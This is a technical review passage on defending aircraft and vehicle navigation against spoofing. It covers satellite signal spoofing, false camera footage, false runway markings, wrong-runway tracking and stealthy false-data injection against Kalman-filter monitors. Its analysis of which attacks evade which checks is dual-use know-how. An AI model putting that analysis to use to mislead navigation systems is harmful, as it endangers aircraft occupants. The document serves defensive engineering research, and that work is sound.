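Lo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Consumer Mass Market Accelerometers for GNSS Anti-Spoofing*, tested a much simpler check on data from a real aircraft. They put a smartphone on an armrest of a Global 5000 business jet and compared the phone's vertical acceleration readings with those from a satellite receiver during four approaches. The correlations between the two sets of readings were 0.93 and 0.96 on the first two approaches.

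The acceleration pattern also differed from one approach to the next, so a recording of one would be a poor match for another. Lo and colleagues compare the pattern to a one-time pad, a random key that two parties use once to encrypt a message. The receiver and the accelerometer share the key because they are on the same aircraft, but the spoofer has to guess it.

Lo and colleagues' check used two tests, one for the average difference between the two accelerations and one for how much that difference varied. A strict rule raised an alarm only when both tests flagged a problem. A more sensitive rule also raised an alarm if the variation test alone flagged often enough. The team then replaced the satellite acceleration with simulated false versions. The times show how long each rule took to raise its first alarm.

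| Satellite acceleration | Strict rule | Sensitive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | No false alarms | One false alarm in four approaches |
| Always zero | All four detected, after 0.5–53 s | All four detected, after 0.5–53 s |
| Genuine but 2 s late | All four detected, after 0.6–47 s | All four detected, after 0.6–3.4 s |
| Genuine but 0.5 s late | None detected | All four detected, after 2.7–32 s |

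The longest times came from the first approach, which began with little vertical movement. In calm air, zero acceleration is a good guess, and a late copy looks almost the same as the original. The one false alarm came from a gap in the satellite data. With only four approaches, the results show the idea can work but cannot establish a false-alarm rate. *Accelerometer Aided GNSS Spoofing Detection Using Wavelet Based Time-Frequency Analysis*, a Virginia Tech thesis from June 2026, describes earlier statistical comparisons of this kind as limited in sensitivity.

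Unlike the monitor for the Boeing 747, this check does not use satellite data to correct the inertial sensors, so a slow attack cannot corrupt them. It also does not compare positions, and Lo and colleagues acknowledge that a spoofer who knows the aircraft's acceleration accurately and with almost no delay could still move the reported position slowly away from the truth.

Honeywell has developed a commercial monitor for one of its aircraft inertial navigation systems. *Mitigating GPS Spoofing Threats with Honeywell GPS-Aided Inertial Systems* (2025) reports simulations that follow RTCA DO-384, the industry standard for inertial systems aided by satellite navigation. In each trial, the aircraft flew straight and level, lost satellite signals for a few seconds and then received false ones for 5 minutes to an hour. To succeed, the system had to detect the false signals, keep its navigation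 accurate without them and recover afterwards.

The monitor met the 99 per cent standard when the false position jumped by 0.3 nautical miles (556 m) and when the false velocity jumped by about 50 m/s. When the false signal accelerated away from the true path, the success rate was 93 per cent, rising to 99.6 per cent at the timing that was easiest to detect.

Error limits this large would be useless for landing, since 556 m is twelve times the width of the example runway. The monitor is built for navigation throughout a flight, and it uses smaller, less accurate inertial sensors than the Boeing 747 analysis assumes. It also tests only the satellites' coarse distance measurements, not the much more precise phase measurements. The results come from Honeywell's own simulations, in which the aircraft did not manoeuvre during the attacks, so the monitor had little unpredictable motion to help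 it detect them.

A slow drift can be hard to detect before it becomes large. Clements, Yoder and Humphreys (2022), in *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles*, cite a position-based monitor that took 15 seconds to detect a drift of 5 m/s. In that time, the false position would drift 75 m, and the aircraft in the example approach would fly more than a kilometre.

Clements and colleagues tested a phase-based monitor on recorded car journeys. They gave the car satellite measurements offset in time by 0.05 to 0.15 seconds as it pulled away from a traffic light. With an alarm limit suited to fairly open streets, the monitor detected all of these attacks within 2 seconds, although the smallest had moved the position by only about half a metre even after 10 seconds. Among tall buildings, where reflections disturb the signals, the limit had to be much higher, and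 the smallest attack would have gone undetected.

### False footage in the camera feed

A feed attack can replace the live images with other footage, such as a recording or a computer-generated approach. If the argument about satellite signals carries over, the footage has to show every movement the real camera would have recorded.

The 4 mm limit does not apply to cameras, because they measure position far less precisely than satellite receivers. Suppose the footage followed the aircraft's sideways position with a random error of 4 m, and the camera's normal error was 13 m. Over all 476 frames of the example approach, the sum of squared innovations would rise by only about 1.5 standard deviations, even if the vision errors were independent, so a test of position alone could easily miss the false signal.

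Rotation should be much harder to imitate. Tanıl and colleagues note that a spoofer who tracks an aircraft's position does not measure its angles. Those angles matter little when spoofing satellite navigation, because a slight turn barely moves the antenna, but a turn of 0.1 degrees shifts the example camera's image by 3.5 pixels. If the camera locates the runway to half a pixel in each frame, two successive frames give the rotation rate to about 0.12 degrees a second. In moderate turbulence at 500 feet, the typical yaw rate is about 1.8 degrees a second, fifteen times that error.

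The next table applies this to three kinds of false footage, using the same yaw rates, 1-pixel normal error and 3.3-pixel limit as the earlier turbulence calculations. For the first two, the check compares the shift between frames with the gyroscope readings. For delayed footage, it compares the runway's position in the image with the position predicted from the aircraft's current attitude. The table assumes that the footage is otherwise correct.

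| False frames rejected | Still air | Light turbulence | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly steady footage | 0.1% | 53% | 75% | 83% |
| Footage from another approach in similar turbulence | 0.1% | 66% | 82% | 88% |
| Live footage delayed by 0.1 s | 0.1% | 31% | 60% | 73% |

In turbulence, the check would reject so many frames that it could identify any of these attacks within a few seconds. It would reject 75 per cent of frames in steady footage, which matches the nuisance rejection rate for a filter without gyroscopes. The mismatch is the same size in both cases, because steady footage lacks the movement that the gyroscopes record, and a filter without gyroscopes fails to predict that movement when it appears in the image.

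The check would also detect some ordinary faults, such as a frozen camera that keeps sending the same image or an overloaded processor that delivers images late. But it could not distinguish a 10-millisecond delay from the timing error it already has to tolerate.

The autopilot's response should also help expose false footage. If the footage shows the aircraft left of the centreline, the autopilot banks right. At 5 degrees of bank, a point 500 pixels from the centre of the real image would move about 44 pixels. Footage that stayed level would immediately conflict with the gyroscope readings, even in still air.

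The remaining case is a steady approach in calm air, with the false runway close enough to the expected path that the autopilot hardly reacts. A designer could add unpredictable motion for this case. Tanıl and colleagues list rapid antenna movement among the existing defences against satellite spoofing. Similarly, a camera mount could turn by a small random angle before each frame, with the angles available only to the check. If the turns were typically 0.05 degrees, or 1.7 pixels, false footage without them would fail a 5-second cumulative test about 99 per cent of the time, assuming independent vision errors and one false alarm in a thousand tests. The mount would need an accurate angle sensor, and its moving parts could introduce new faults.

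A more direct defence is for the camera to attach a cryptographic signature and a timestamp to each image. The software could then reject altered, replaced or old images in any weather. It would still need the motion check to catch camera faults, since a faulty camera could sign a bad image.

An attack that edits live images is harder to detect from motion than one that replaces them, because the background keeps all its real movement. The false part has to move with the background, but the attacker can work out that motion from the images. Checking the images' signature would detect the edit, but comparing their motion with gyroscope data might not.

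### False markings on the ground

A scene attack reproduces all of this motion automatically. When a gust turns the aircraft, the camera turns with it, and false markings move across the image as a real runway would. The images arrive without extra delay, and any vibration or bending of the fuselage affects them in the normal way. The attacker does not have to track the aircraft or know how it is moving.

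The closest parallel in the satellite research is a method Clements and colleagues considered for simulating attacks, which adds an offset to the genuine satellite measurements. The altered data still contain all the car's real movements, including every bump in the road, so a test that looks for missing bumps finds nothing unless the offset changes abruptly. Clements and colleagues preferred to use measurements from a different moment, because a real spoofer could not know the bumps in advance. Markings on the ground produce a similar offset without requiring the attacker to know the bumps, because the camera records them itself.

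The autopilot's reaction does not reveal a scene attack either. If the aircraft turns towards a false centreline, the camera films the real turn and the INS measures it, so both record the same motion. The only possible discrepancy is in the runway's location, which the software can detect only if it has an accurate position from another source.

Turbulence can even make a scene attack harder to detect. It adds no mismatch between the false markings and the gyroscope readings, but it increases the errors that the check has to tolerate. With the variable threshold described earlier, a sideways error that would normally fail the check can pass while the aircraft is rotating quickly. A gust could therefore help false markings pass, even though it would expose a recording in the camera feed.

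A scene that changes during the approach is a partial exception. Fixed markings do not need to respond to the aircraft's movements, but if lights or a projected image had to, the attacker would need to track the aircraft and would face the same errors and delays as a satellite spoofer.

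## Which false outputs move as a real runway would?

A false output can pass every temporal check if the software measures the aircraft's position from the wrong object fixed to the ground. A parallel runway is the simplest example. Its image moves, turns and grows correctly because the aircraft is flying towards it. Inertial sensors cannot reveal the mistake because they measure changes in the aircraft's motion, not the runway's location. Slow drifts in the output can also pass, but only up to a size that depends on the accuracy of the inertial navigation system.

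### Why a constant offset leaves no trace

Suppose that from the first frame onwards the camera tracks an object that makes every sideways position wrong by *b*. If *p*ₖ is the aircraft's true sideways position at frame *k* and *n*ₖ is the ordinary vision error, the camera reports

*z*ₖ = *p*ₖ + *b* + *n*ₖ.

A filter with no other source takes its starting position from the first output, so its estimate also starts out wrong by *b*. The INS then adds the distance the aircraft actually moved, which carries the offset forward unchanged. The prediction for frame *k* is *p*ₖ + *b* + *q*ₖ, where *q*ₖ is the ordinary prediction error. The innovation is therefore

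*ν*ₖ = (*p*ₖ + *b* + *n*ₖ) − (*p*ₖ + *b* + *q*ₖ) = *n*ₖ − *q*ₖ.

The offset *b* cancels out of this innovation. The filter corrects its estimate by a fraction of the innovation, so the estimate stays wrong by *b*, and the same happens in the next frame. Every innovation is therefore exactly what it would have been with the right runway. The single-frame test, the sum over a window and CUSUM use only the innovations, so none of them can detect the offset, whether it is 3 m or 300 m and however good the IMU is.

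Starting the filter from a correct position helps only if the check reacts quickly. With a correct start, the first innovation contains the whole offset, so a large offset fails the test. But an offset of 30 m is inside the 43 m limit used in earlier examples, so most frames pass. If the filter gives each frame a weight of one tenth, the average innovation falls to 14 m after 7 frames and to less than 4 m after 20 frames, or just over 3 seconds, because the filter has by then adopted nearly all of the offset.

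Robotics researchers have proved a more general version of this result. They call a quantity observable if the measurements are enough to determine it. According to *Visual-Inertial Navigation* (2019), a review of the field, a single camera and an IMU leave the three position coordinates and heading unobservable. Moving the vehicle and all its surroundings together 200 m sideways, or turning them together about a vertical axis, would not change the images or the inertial readings. Roll and pitch are observable because gravity gives the IMU a fixed vertical. A landing system gets its position from the runway's surveyed coordinates in a database, which works only if the object in the image is that runway.

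Heading is less of a problem for an airliner, whose INS normally finds north before departure by sensing the Earth's rotation. A check against the INS heading would catch a false runway pointing 3 degrees away from the published heading, but not a parallel runway or a taxiway alongside the real one.

Software can easily choose the wrong object, such as a parallel runway. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) models a landing system that keeps the runway candidate with the highest confidence score, provided the score is above a minimum. The score measures how much an object looks like a runway, not whether it is the runway the crew intends to use. If the highest score alternates between two parallel runways, the output jumps and a check over time can catch the error. If the wrong runway scores higher in every frame, the output is smooth and passes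 the check. A steadier detector would therefore remove the jumps that reveal the error, but it could still choose the wrong runway.

A taxiway passes the checks if it is about as wide as the runway. A narrower taxiway gives the wrong closing speed, which the growth-rate check can detect as the aircraft approaches. False markings on the ground could have the correct width, so they could pass too.

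Neither the single-frame corner test nor the protection level that Beyer Bruvik and colleagues calculate fills this gap. Their bound covers an undetected fault in one corner, but tracking the wrong runway shifts all the corners together.

### Five errors and three checks

The table shows how each kind of check responds to five kinds of error. It assumes the aircraft has an INS but no other measurement of its position.

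| Error | Motion limits | Comparison with inertial data | Feature tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, such as 200 m between frames | Rejects it | Rejects it | Keeps it out of the existing track |
| Oscillation from side to side | Rejects it if the implied acceleration is too high | Detects it if it is large compared with vision noise | Accepts it if each step is small |
| Wrong scale, such as a database width 10% too small | Accepts it, since a headwind would look the same | Detects it in the last 1 to 2 km if the INS has an independent velocity | Accepts it, since the fractional growth is correct |
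| Slow drift | Accepts it | Detects it only if it exceeds the possible INS error and the vision noise | Accepts it |
| Constant offset from the first frame | Accepts it unless the reported position is outside the approach cone | Accepts it if the filter took its position from the camera | Accepts it |

The wrong-scale result depends on where the INS velocity came from. If the filter also took velocity from the camera, it would estimate the aircraft's speed as 63 m/s instead of 70 m/s, and only acceleration could reveal the error.

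*Quantifying Motion Excitation for Metric Scale Observability in Monocular Visual-Inertial Odometry* (Hailu, Gebregziabher and colleagues, 2026) explains that an accelerometer can reveal a scale error in image-based motion estimates only while the vehicle is accelerating. The accelerometer measures the real acceleration, while the acceleration calculated from images contains the scale error. The information about scale is proportional to the square of the acceleration, so there is none at constant speed in a straight line.

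The test used a small wheeled robot on paths 3 m long, and the scale error was 9.2 per cent on a straight line, 6.4 per cent on a circle and 4.8 per cent on a figure of eight. These figures come from one slow robot with a cheap IMU, but a steady final approach has the same weakness as the straight line. Even if the example aircraft banked at 10 degrees for 5 seconds and moved 22 m sideways, a camera with a 10 per cent scale error would understate the movement by only about 2 m, which is well within vision noise.

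*Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2021) cites a proof that the scale cannot be recovered under constant acceleration either if the accelerometer may have an unknown constant error, and adds a direct range measurement to recover it. Many aircraft already have a suitable instrument, the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground. If the runway width in the database were 10 per cent too small, the camera would put the example aircraft at a height of 38 m when it was at 42 m, half a kilometre from the runway threshold. Over level ground, the altimeter could show that difference.

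### How far can a slow drift go?

An INS can rule out a drift only if the drift is larger than the error the INS could have made itself. If its velocity may be wrong by *v* at the start and its acceleration by *a* throughout, its position after *t* seconds may be wrong by

*D* = *v t* + ½ *a t*².

Over the 79 seconds of the example approach, a velocity error of 0.1 m/s contributes 7.9 m and an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² contributes 31 m, for a total of about 39 m. With a better INS whose acceleration error is 0.0005 m/s², the acceleration error contributes only 1.6 m and the total is about 9.5 m.

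The runway's edge is 22.5 m from its centreline. With the poorer INS, a false output could lead the aircraft from the centreline to the edge in 58 seconds, and to 17 m beyond it by the end, without contradicting the inertial data. With the better INS, the centre of the aircraft would stay at least 13 m inside the edge. To keep the total deviation below 22.5 m, the acceleration error must stay under about 0.005 m/s². If tilt were the only cause of that error, the INS's attitude error would have to stay within about 0.03 degrees.

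These figures would apply to a camera with no noise. In the model of correlated vision errors used earlier, the average of 5 seconds of frames has a standard deviation of 8.5 m, so the limit must be 28 m to keep false alarms to one in a thousand. Even with a perfect INS, a drift would have to reach 28 m before that test had an even chance of detecting it. A good camera becomes more precise near the runway, but by then there is less time to act.

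The bound also holds only if the INS has not been corrected using the false outputs. Similar checks on satellite navigation have been slow. Clements and colleagues cite a position-based check for cars that took 3 minutes to detect spoofing, more than twice the length of the example approach.

### What the autopilot does

An autopilot that follows a false output makes the aircraft's real motion agree with it. Suppose the aircraft is on the correct centreline at 3 nautical miles, but the camera is tracking a parallel runway 200 m to the right, so its output places the aircraft 200 m left of the centreline. If the aircraft stayed on the correct centreline, the approach-cone check would reject this output about 2.9 km from the aiming point, where the cone's half-width shrinks to 200 m.

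The autopilot turns right long before then. At 10 degrees of bank, it can move the aircraft 200 m sideways and straighten out in about 22 seconds. The camera and the INS both record this real movement, so they agree. The camera output then shows the aircraft on the centreline and glide path, without the 200 m deviation that had been its only unusual value.

The autopilot also masks drift in the camera output. If the output drifts left at 0.3 m/s, the autopilot steers the aircraft right at the same speed, so the output shows no sideways movement and motion limits do not reject it. The output still disagrees with the INS as much as it would without the autopilot.

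Jovanov and Pajic (2017), in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, derive this for any linear system with a Kalman filter. For a position measured along one axis, their equation reduces to

Δ*ν*ₖ = Δ*e*ₖ₋₁ + *a*ₖ,

where *a*ₖ is the false part of the measurement, Δ*e* is the resulting change in the filter's error (true position minus estimate), and Δ*ν* is the change in the innovation. The control commands do not appear, because the filter already takes them into account. In a landing system, the inertial measurements do the same job. For a constant offset that the filter has already adopted, Δ*e* is −*b* and *a* is *b*, so the innovation does not change.

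The equation adds the false part to a genuine measurement, which describes false markings on the ground well but not replaced footage.

### When can an undetectable error do harm?

Jovanov and Pajic also show that, in a linear system, an attacker can make the estimation error grow without limit while barely raising the alarm rate if and only if three conditions hold: the system has a kind of error that does not die out by itself, only the falsified sensors respond to that error, and false data can produce it. Sideways position meets the first condition because an aircraft 20 m off the centreline has no natural tendency to return. It can also meet the second if the camera is the only sensor that measures position relative to the runway. The second condition fails if there is another position sensor that the attacker has not touched.

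Their detectors all add up squared innovations in some way. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, ask what *any* detector could achieve in a system steered partly by images. They define an attack as strictly stealthy if no detector is more likely to raise an alarm during the attack than in normal operation. An attack is *ε*-stealthy if no detector's probability of raising an alarm during the attack exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than *ε*. If *ε* is 0.1, a detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate could catch the attack at most 11 per cent of the time.

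Stealth alone does no damage, so an attack is defined as successful if it both stays *ε*-stealthy throughout and moves the system at least a distance *α* from where it should be. For the example runway, *α* could be 22.5 m.

To prove that an attack is stealthy, Khazraei and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. An attack is *ε*-stealthy if the divergence between the data under attack and normal data is at most

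ln(1 / (1 − *ε*²)).

This is a demanding standard. Suppose an attack shifted all 476 innovations of the example approach by the same amount, and each had an independent error of 13 m. The shift could be at most about 8 cm to meet the formula with *ε* = 0.1. Larger shifts may still escape a particular detector, but the theorem does not guarantee it. A constant offset that the filter adopted from the first frame does not shift the innovations.

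The main results concern attacks that begin after a period of normal operation. They assume an attacker who knows how the system moves and can alter both the images and the readings of other sensors. They also assume that the vision error stays within a known bound near the normal path, and that the controller reliably brings the system back to that path. Under these assumptions, Khazraei and colleagues find sufficient conditions for a successful attack to exist:

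- **Nonlinear systems.** An attack is easier to hide when the attacker has an accurate estimate of the system's current state. It also takes effect sooner if errors grow quickly without control.
- **Linear systems with linear control.** If uncontrolled errors grow, an attack can push the system arbitrarily far from its path. The attacker does not need an estimate of the current state. How stealthy the attack is depends on the size of the initial error and on the vision error.

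A better controller can therefore make a system more vulnerable. The controller responds to the false position by bringing it back to the normal path. The faster it does so, the more closely the recorded data resemble an ordinary flight, while the real vehicle moves away from that path. Keeping the software secret also offers limited protection. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) finds that, for linear systems, the attacker must know how the system moves and what its sensors measure, but doesn't need to know the controller or the Kalman filter's weights.

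A large vision error weakens the guarantee that an attack will go undetected. Khazraei and colleagues interpret this as greater resilience, though control is also worse. It would be a poor reason to choose a noisy camera, because their conditions for a stealthy attack are sufficient but not necessary. As they point out, a system that does not meet them may still be vulnerable.

Researchers simulated attacks on two systems. One was an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on its end, in which a small error grows rapidly because the rod starts to fall. The other was a car keeping to its lane at 25 m/s, with a camera and a heading sensor. A small heading error moves the car sideways at a constant rate, so the position error grows only in proportion to time. In 1,000 simulated runs with false-alarm rates set to 5 per cent, neither a chi-squared test nor CUSUM raised more alarms during the attack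 than before it.

An approach resembles the car more than the pendulum. Moving the example aircraft 22.5 m in 79 seconds would take a steady drift of 0.28 m/s, or an error of 0.23 degrees in the direction of flight. The theory allows errors of any size given enough time, but a landing is short, and the better INS could in principle rule out this drift. The attacker in the car study could also alter the heading readings, whereas someone who can change only the camera's view cannot make the aircraft's INS readings match a false drift.

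### Drone tests

Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023), in *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, simulated a small drone that used a camera to follow a marker on a moving vehicle or land on it. Their attack altered the images and the drone's other sensor readings together. It moved the drone about 3 m off course while it followed the marker and about 1 m while it landed. The detectors raised alarms about 1 per cent of the time, the same as their false-alarm rate.

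The attack was much easier to detect when it altered only the images. In one of the two tasks, a chi-squared detector caught 79 per cent of the attacks when the drone was 0.4 m off course and all of them at 0.6 m or more. In the other, it caught 81 per cent at 0.5 m. However, the drone also had GPS, which measures position directly. A landing system that takes over because satellite navigation has failed would have no GPS position to compare with the images.

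In *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature*, Kim, Narendran and colleagues (2024) altered data from drone sensors other than cameras. They moved the drones tens of metres off course without detection, but only up to 2.5 m when the drones used a stronger detector called SAVIOR.

### What would expose these errors?

An independent measurement of position would immediately reveal a constant offset larger than the combined errors of the two sources. Klushyn and colleagues note that vision-based landing does not depend on ILS transmitters or directly on satellite navigation, so either could provide the comparison. Both have faults. For example, aircraft and vehicles on the ground can disturb ILS signals. Either system may also be unavailable when a camera is most useful.

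The reference has to measure position along the direction of the error. A barometric altimeter would not reveal that the camera had detected a parallel runway at the same elevation, or false markings on level ground short of the real runway, because the aircraft's height above either is the same as its height above the real runway.

The reference can be intermittent. Jovanov and Pajic prove that occasional genuine measurements are enough to keep a stealthy error bounded, even if the attacker knows when they will arrive. If the system tracks position and velocity along one axis but measures only position, two genuine measurements in a row are enough, provided there is a limit on the gap between such pairs. In the drift calculation for the poorer INS, a trusted update every 30 seconds that restored the velocity to within 0.1 m/s would reduce the 39 m to 7.5 m, plus the update's own error.

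Jovanov and Pajic obtain their genuine measurements by adding authentication codes to some sensor messages. In three automotive case studies, authenticating fewer than 10 per cent of the messages was enough for satisfactory control. Like signed camera images, these codes could limit a feed attack on a landing system but not false markings, which would still appear in a genuine image.

The other option is to align the INS before the camera is used, by giving it an accurate position, velocity and attitude from a trusted source. The software must then keep a copy of the inertial solution that no camera output corrects during the approach. Restarting that copy from the camera output every 10 seconds, as a test for drift might do, would carry any constant offset in the output into the copy. If the starting position were accurate to 2 m, the better INS would be within about 12 m after 79 seconds,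 which is accurate enough to reject a runway 200 m away with a wide margin. If the last trusted position were 10 minutes old, the same formula gives an error of about 150 m, and the software could no longer rule out a taxiway 140 m from the runway.

The source used for alignment must be correct. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) warns that an aircraft's inertial navigation system (INS) accumulates errors and loses integrity when it receives false satellite positions. If spoofing had shifted the INS position by 200 m before the approach, the check could reject the real runway and accept a parallel one.
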